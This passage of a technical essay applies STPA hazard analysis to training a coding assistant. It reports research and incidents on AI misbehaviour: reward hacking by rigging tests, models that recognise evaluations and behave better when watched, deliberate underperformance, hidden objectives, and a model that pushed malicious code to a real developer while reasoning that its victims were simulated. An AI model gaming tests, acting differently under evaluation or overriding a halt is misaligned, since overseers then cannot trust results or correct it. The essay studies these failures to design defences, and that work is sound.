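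If the explanation is right, the developers' process model is missing information about how the AI model responds to an update. At Moerdijk, the corresponding gap was about how the catalyst reacted with ethylbenzene, and a laboratory test would have filled it. A training team can run a similar test by training two small models, one with the new line and one without, and comparing them. Adding another sensor to the main run wouldn't provide this information, at least until the damage is in the weights.

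The repair may also leave the unwanted trait in place but limit it to certain contexts. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way rarely showed the trait by default but had still learned it, and that it could return under prompts resembling the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. H-2 describes this kind of context-dependent tendency, so an intervention against H-2 may also cause it and needs its own entry in the analysis.

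Training on correct outcomes may still teach a model the wrong behavior. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had a model write solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only the honest ones, and trained the model on them without that prompt. The model then hacked more than before, in some cases on problems from the same distribution as the training set. The likely cause is the written reasoning that came with the solutions. In an analysis added to the paper, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests. This result doesn't fit neatly under goal misgeneralization, whose definition requires new conditions. But LS-5 still applies in part, since a grader that checks only the final code can't distinguish two ways of arriving at it.

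### Models that recognize tests

Evaluating the assistant in repositories where tests and requests conflict can help with LS-5 and LS-6, but less so if the model can distinguish evaluations from real use. A policy that behaves well only in evaluations would then get the same results as one that behaves well everywhere, so test results, like the training feedback, would not show which policy the model had learned.

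The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, suggests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is a practical concern. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

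In STPA's worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Only 400 of 10,000 random tests would then be informative, and the chance of missing a difference that appears once in 10,000 requests would rise from 37 to 96 percent. The team would need 250,000 tests to bring it back to 37 percent. These figures are upper bounds, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently.

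How often models act differently is much less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

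A model may suspect that it is being evaluated without saying so in its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. When the model did voice suspicion, that could be enough to stop an evaluation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the model's system card on the evaluation company Apollo Research, which saw so much voiced awareness in preliminary testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

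During an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in the follow-up investigation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October 2026 about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the better behaviour. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the tests, so more tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

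Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The release authority should therefore give a failed evaluation heavy weight, and a passed one less weight the more it looked like a test.

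A team can estimate that amount. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that those evaluations looked artificial to the model. A team could use the same technique to find its least realistic evaluations and rewrite them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment. Given the newer figures, though, a team would have to repeat that check for each new model.

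### Evidence from inside the model

The proof that scores can't separate f₁ from f₂ applies only to measurements of behaviour. Two models can give identical answers on every training request and still have different weights, so an instrument that reads the weights or the internal activity could in principle tell them apart. In STPA's terms, it would be a new feedback channel to the training team. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* describes such instruments as better suited to development than to operation, and development is when the coding assistant's developers need them.

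In the CoinRun study, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin and found that it had learned to value the end of the level. They needed the images without a coin to make this comparison. A probe for the coding assistant also needs examples that separate the two goals. If the team trains it only on sessions in which the tests and the request agree, it can't distinguish "the code does what the customer asked" from "the tests pass" any better than the graders could. Somebody still has to think of a conflict between the tests and the request and produce examples of it, although a few dozen might be enough and no customer needs to be involved.

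Audits try to get around this by having people search without knowing what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them its objective. Three teams identified the objective using interpretability, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to model internals because models increasingly recognize tests.

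This is the best evidence that this kind of channel can work, but a planted objective differs from a misgeneralized one. The auditors knew there was probably something to find, and the training had explicitly taught the model about the objective. Taylor, giving a personal view and not AISI's, writes that auditors can usually find hidden goals when the model is aware of them, but that this may be an easy version of the problem. The waiter who recommends expensive dishes has perhaps never put his habit into words, and the coding assistant may have nothing to report if asked about its goal. In December 2025, UK AISI ran an auditing game to test ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform, and the auditors could not reliably tell those models from ordinary ones.

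Interpretability researchers have become more modest about what they can deliver soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes transcripts less informative. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of the company's production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes a comparable change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. For LS-7, interpretability can therefore serve as a sensor whose alarms are worth investigating, but the release authority shouldn't treat the absence of an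 alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) handles the uncertainty by separating misalignment that shows up almost everywhere from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that an unknown and severe case of the first kind is very unlikely. For the second kind, which includes H-2, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report draws on evidence about how Anthropic trained its models as well as how they behaved.

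Other industries routinely use that last sort of evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that many safety arguments for AI amount to saying that developers found nothing wrong at deployment. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the case. For the coding assistant, the choice of training tasks is a relevant decision that is easy to inspect. A programmer could search the tasks for repositories in which an existing test contradicts the request. If there are none, the team knows before the first update that no score in the run can distinguish an assistant that aims to do what the customer wants from one that aims to pass the tests.

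## Writing requirements and checking the analysis

An analyst finishes an STPA by turning the loss scenarios into requirements, each with an owner and a way to check whether the owner has met it. For example, searching the training tasks for conflicting tests helps only if someone is required to do it before the run starts.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Every requirement should trace back to a hazard. In H-1 (reward hacking), for example, an assistant gets high scores by rigging tests. The hacking spreads if the training team doesn't halt the run once it appears (UCA-8). The team may not halt the run because it watches only the average reward, which rises along with the hacking (LS-4). The team therefore needs a grader whose verdicts don't count toward the score.

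In H-2 (goal misgeneralization), a released assistant puts passing a test ahead of the customer's request. The release authority may promote the assistant after developers have tested it only under training-like conditions (UCA-10), because it did what customers asked in every evaluation (LS-6). Developers therefore need to test it under conditions absent from training.

Slow checks and slow decisions can also lead to UCA-8, and each needs its own scenario. In LS-8, the team reads transcripts so rarely that hacking becomes common between readings. In LS-9, the team finds the hacking in time, but two managers disagree about it and neither has the authority to stop the run.

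| | Requirement | Traces back to | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | At least one grader shall stay out of the score and out of the choice between checkpoints. | LS-4, UCA-8, H-1 | Training team |
| R-2 | No more than 20 updates shall pass between evaluations. | LS-8, UCA-8, H-1 | Training team |
| R-3 | A named person on duty shall halt the run within 10 updates of an alarm, unless that person has shown the alarm to be false. | LS-9, UCA-8, H-1 | The person named |
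| R-4 | The release authority shall not promote a checkpoint until developers have tested it on kinds of conflict between test and request that were absent from training. | LS-6, UCA-10, H-2 | Release authority |

The numbers in R-2 and R-3 depend on how much hacking the company will tolerate. Suppose it wants every run to stop before the assistant hacks in 20 percent of sessions. The alarm goes off at 5 percent, and the odds of a hack grow by 5 percent per update. Going from 5 to 20 percent multiplies the odds by 4.75, which takes

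ln 4.75 / ln 1.05 ≈ 32 updates

The reaction time plus the gap between checks must therefore stay below 32 updates. A gap of 20 and a reaction time of 10 meet this limit. If the odds grew by 10 percent per update, the limit would be 16, and the company could meet both requirements and still exceed its own ceiling. For this reason, the analyst should record the assumed growth rate beside the requirements.

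R-1 has a different weakness. The team could meet it with a grader that catches nothing, so it needs to specify a minimum performance. For example, programmers could plant 50 hacked sessions among ordinary ones and require the grader to flag at least 45. Passing this test would still show only that the grader catches the kinds of hack the programmers thought of.

### Requirements as claims in a safety case

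A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes an eight-step pattern for building one from an STPA.

For the coding assistant, the top claim is that the company can safely release a specific checkpoint to customers who work in a stated range of repositories. This is divided into claims that the release will not lead to each loss, and each of those is divided into claims that the company has prevented the hazards that could lead to that loss. The next levels cover the control actions that prevent each hazard, the ways each action could be unsafe, and the loss scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action. The lowest level is evidence that the requirements are met.

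| | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R-1 | The team can see hacking that the score rewards. | Software settings showing that the grader's output never reaches the optimizer; its results on planted hacks; a record of how the team chose between checkpoints |
| R-2 | Hacking cannot spread for more than 20 updates without a check. | A log of evaluations, with the update number of each |
| R-3 | Somebody can stop the run and will do so in time. | A written appointment, a duty rota, and timed results from unannounced drills |
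| R-4 | The assistant follows the request when a test contradicts it. | Results on the conflicting repositories; a search showing that training contained no conflicts of those kinds |

Evidence needs an argument connecting it to the claim it supports. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published safety case for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. R-4 could have the same gap. If the assistant follows the request in all of 300 randomly chosen conflicting repositories, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in repositories like those is below about 1 percent. To apply that result to customers' repositories, the company also has to argue that the conflicts there resemble the ones it tested, and that the assistant did not behave better because it recognized a test.

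Traceability is most useful when something changes. If the company gives the assistant internet access, an analyst can find the affected control actions in the diagram and follow them to the claims that need revising. Mylius also argues that the pattern builds confidence that the case has missed no loss scenario. That seems too generous, because any scenario missing from the STPA will also be missing from the safety case, with no claim to show reviewers that evidence is lacking.

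Other industries make someone responsible for the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs, in which a company tracks each hazard it has to mitigate, and "risk owners", who decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. At the coding assistant's company, the release authority would own the risk that the assistant has learned a goal nobody listed.

### Feeding findings back into training

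Requirements can also change the training. In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues train a policy, look for hazards, alter the reward or the training conditions, and test again in a loop. They train their drone on the whole mission because its skills depend on one another, but they test the parts separately. They divide the mission into phases, and also propose finding parts by grouping situations in which the policy's internal activity is similar and by asking experts for natural divisions.

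They then disturb each part systematically. The method covers noisy sensors, a partly blocked field of view, readings that arrive up to five frames late, slow motors, fog and wind. Their demonstration varied only the wind and the obstacles. After 20 million training steps, the drone flew around an obstacle 20 times under each condition:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
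| Three trees, no wind | 90% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like those in training. They also propose training it for 3 million more steps at each wind level and adding a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results of this retraining to later work, so the study shows how to find a weakness but does not yet show that the loop removes it. They also give no figures for landing, although it was part of the mission.

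The operating limit is based on little evidence. One failure in 20 flights is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 22 percent.

Once the drone has trained in a 9-metre wind, new test flights in that wind still measure how well it flies there, but they no longer show how it copes with conditions its developers forgot. If the drone will mostly meet ordinary wind, the first measurement may be the one that matters.

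For the coding assistant, the loss is greater. Suppose the team finds that the assistant obeys outdated tests, adds 200 repositories with outdated tests to the training data, and sees the problem disappear. The assistant may have learned to do what the customer asks, or it may have learned to ignore tests older than the request. In the second case, it will still obey a new test that one of the customer's colleagues wrote by mistake. The team can't tell which it learned by adding more repositories with outdated tests.

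The team can protect its tests by sorting conflicts into kinds and keeping some kinds out of training. For example, it might train on conflicts involving outdated tests and hold back those involving tests with typos, tests copied from another country's payroll rules, and tests that contradict each other. If the assistant fails on a held-back kind, the team can train on it but then has to invent a replacement. A log of which findings led to which training changes would show how many unused kinds are left.

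A measurement can lose its independence in the same way. Senczyszyn and colleagues scored the test flights with a penalty that grew as the drone's LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, showed it closer to an obstacle than the 0.25-metre limit. They then added a penalty for the same fault to the training reward. If both penalties rely on the LiDAR, training could favour flight paths on which the sensor misses a branch, and the test would miss the branch too. The simulator's record of the drone's true position would be a safer basis for the test.

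### When to stop looking for scenarios

An analyst can always think of one more loss scenario, so the search needs a stopping point. John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, wrote a more formal procedure after users complained that the fourth step felt ad hoc compared with the third. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts the scenarios for each unsafe control action into four classes.

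A scenario's class depends on the answers to yes-or-no questions about a situation in which the dangerous context is real. If the controller took the unsafe action, the scenario is in class 1 if the controller's feedback correctly showed the context and class 2 if it did not. If the controller acted safely, the scenario is in class 3 if the process received something other than the right command, or nothing, and class 4 if the process received the right command and still behaved unsafely.

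For UCA-8, in which the training team doesn't halt a run after hacking has appeared, the classes give:

| Class | Scenario |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | Transcripts show the hacking, but nobody has the authority to halt the run (LS-9). |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The team watches only the average reward (LS-4) or reads transcripts too seldom (LS-8). |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The team halts the run, but an AI agent that manages training jobs takes the halt for a crash and restarts the run. |
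| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The training software receives the halt but goes on applying updates from sessions already in its queue. |

The last two rows are new. The scenarios numbered so far, LS-1 to LS-9, all belong to class 1 or 2, because the analysis concentrated on what people and graders know. An empty row in a table prompts an analyst to ask whether a halt reaches the software, which nothing in the literature on reward hacking would have done.

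Thomas tells analysts to look for solutions to these broad scenarios before refining them. An engineer may find a simple fix, such as a stop that only a person can undo, which may make detailed scenarios for that row unnecessary. For the rest, the analyst asks why each scenario could happen, both with a broken part and with every part working as designed. On a real project, experts answered this question in under 15 minutes. For more rigor, the analyst can go through the parts of the controller one at a time: its responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode and any other inputs.

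The analyst stops refining a class 1 scenario at the edge of the controller. Once the analyst has identified an input that would make the controller act unsafely, the causes of that input belong to class 2. If the input is an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst adds it to the list from step 3 and analyses it there. These rules keep the analyst from following one chain of causes indefinitely and repeating it under every heading.

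Thomas illustrates the method with the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, and the touchdown sensors, operating within their specification, registered the vibration as a landing. The software then shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. According to Thomas, the software lacked a requirement to prevent engine cutoff without an active landing indication, and the safety assessment, which relied on fault trees and a form of failure mode analysis, did not reveal the omission.

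Given a control diagram and a list of unsafe control actions, every scenario falls into one of the four classes, because the questions leave no other possibility. But the possible reasons within each class are open-ended, and the classes can't reveal an unsafe control action that nobody listed. Step 3 of the coding assistant's analysis had no entry for choosing the training tasks until the work on H-2 exposed the gap. Before then, an analyst could have filled in all four classes for every existing entry and declared the analysis complete.

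Thomas, who developed the procedure, reports that it has found overlooked scenarios in every application so far, including catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. He also reports that it takes longer to teach. He doesn't say how many scenarios it missed, and nobody can count those until accidents reveal them.

### Variation between analysts, and the lack of probabilities

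Thomas expects the formal rules to make results depend less on who does the analysis, but the rules can't remove all the judgement. For example, in LS-3, unit tests give full marks to code that recognizes their five inputs. If the analyst counts the source code as available to the tests, the feedback was adequate and the scenario belongs to class 1. If the analyst counts only the five outputs as available, it belongs to class 2. The first reading suggests changing the grading rule, and the second suggests adding information.

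*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. It presents its results as one defensible application of a method meant to make such judgements open to audit. A company could measure the variation by having two teams analyse the same training run separately. The overlap between their lists of hazards would show how much the results depend on the team, though both teams could miss the same hazards.

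STPA also produces no probabilities. The four requirements all cost money, and the analysis doesn't show which would prevent the most harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* leaves its findings unranked because public records contain no incident frequencies from which to estimate likelihood. In response to the charge of subjectivity, Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best basis available when data are sparse and the potential harm is severe. An analyst can still narrow the work by severity, though not by likelihood, by choosing the worst loss and pursuing only the unsafe control actions that lead to it.

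### How STPA has performed in comparisons

Existing comparisons of STPA with other safety analysis methods cover conventional systems. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students, who were beginners, identified more kinds of software safety requirements with STPA but took longer to apply it. They found the three methods about equally easy to use.

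The advantage may be smaller for people who know a method well. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

Google has tried STPA on software that is closer to a training pipeline. In a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, and that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the defects they identified beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a good result for a small effort, but the estimate involves hindsight, and the pilot didn't compare STPA with another method given the same effort.

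Google's engineers gave a fuller account of one incident in a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association. A program at Google reduces the computing resources reserved for a service if the service isn't using them all. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new share well below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could object, but it wasn't designed to notify anyone, and the result was a major outage. The engineers write that feedback paths are often less well understood than control paths. They have since found hundreds of scenarios in other systems, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks.

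### Language models as analysts

Much of an STPA is filling in structured tables, so it is natural to give the work to a language model. Mylius argues that dividing the analysis into defined, traceable tasks for a model is more practical than asking it an open question about risks.

*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which ChatGPT and Gemini carried out an STPA without help, as well as an analysis using FRAM, a method that studies how normal variations in work combine. ChatGPT generally did better, but neither model used systems thinking or built on its own earlier answers. The second fault is especially damaging in STPA because each step depends on the one before. If a loss scenario doesn't match a listed unsafe control action, the resulting requirement can't be traced back to a hazard. Models have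 improved a lot since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* used models in a more limited role. One instance drafted loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, another grouped them, and the analysts reviewed the output. The analysts warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios get attention and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

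If the coding assistant's company uses version 1 of the assistant to draft the analysis of version 2, and version 1 tends to treat passing tests as success, it may overlook the same assumption in the control diagram. The company could check for this by deleting known entries from a finished analysis, or removing a feedback arrow from the diagram, and seeing whether the model notices. Any gap the model misses is a reason for people to review that part of the analysis themselves.

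### The same assistant under FMEA and a fault tree

In FMEA, the analyst lists a system's parts, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects up through the system. For the coding assistant, one possible failure is that the server running the reward model returns an earlier session's score after a crash. Analysts commonly rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. If this failure is rated 6, 3 and 7, the product is 126, and it ranks above a failure with a product of 40. The numbers are rough, but they give analysts an order in which to address failures, which STPA does not.

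A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For the event "the company releases an assistant that rigs tests", three things might all have to go wrong: the graders reward rigging, the held-out grader misses it, and the release review misses it. If each has a 10 percent chance and they are independent, the event has a probability of

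0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If all three checks use the same unit tests, they will nearly always fail together, so the probability that all three fail is close to 10 percent, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. Fault tree analysts can include such common causes, but they first have to notice that the checks share tests.

| Problem | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model's server returns an old score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
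| Three checks rely on the same unit tests | Unlikely | If the analyst looks for common causes | Yes |
| Nobody has the authority to halt the run | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Nobody can withdraw a released model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| No training task has a test that contradicts the request | Unlikely | Unlikely | If the analyst asks which other goals would score as well |
| The assistant learns a shortcut that nobody has imagined | No | No | No |
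| One added line in the training requests changes what the assistant learns | No | No | No |

"Unlikely" refers to the questions each method prompts an analyst to ask. A thoughtful analyst could write "no authority to halt" on an FMEA worksheet, but the worksheet wouldn't prompt them to, because no part has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* set both methods aside for similar reasons. FMEA focuses on individual component failures, and fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

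The last two rows matter most for goal misgeneralization. None of these analyses would have revealed the agent's preference for a yellow gem over a red line or the effect of an inoculation prompt, because both depend on how a network generalizes. Researchers discovered them by training models and observing the results.

### Whether STPA only restates what researchers knew

An alignment researcher could recognize all the important loss scenarios in the list. LS-1 draws on work by Lang and colleagues, LS-4 on Gao and colleagues, and LS-5 on Langosco and colleagues. An analyst who had never read their papers would probably have written only "the unit tests are inadequate". The STPA therefore added very little to existing explanations of how reward hacking and goal misgeneralization arise.

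Its defenders can reply that developers often know about a problem when no one is responsible for dealing with it. OpenAI, for instance, knew of the risk of sycophancy before its GPT-4o update. The analysis of the coding assistant also showed that there was no way to withdraw a released model, a gap that papers on reward hacking would not have revealed.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* found similar gaps in published safety frameworks, where no one was assigned the control actions of pausing or restricting a model, reporting incidents, maintaining the access policy, or assessing catastrophic risk. The companies may have assigned people to these actions without naming them publicly. The finding came from STECA, a method related to STPA that is used on early design documents, so it supports this family of methods more than STPA itself.

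A company could produce R-3 with much less work by listing known problems with a name beside each. But the list would not show whether the person named receives the information the job requires, or whether a halt takes effect once that person orders it. Analysts ask those questions when they model the control loop, and Google's unannounced quota cut shows that competent engineers can fail to ask them.

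The disagreement therefore depends on why known problems reach released models. If developers mostly lack knowledge of how training shapes a model, more experiments will help more than more diagrams. If they have the knowledge but nobody acts on it in time, STPA addresses the right problem. The pilot that Mylius recommends would provide some evidence. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat, compare their findings with the risks the company has already identified, and record how much effort the work took.
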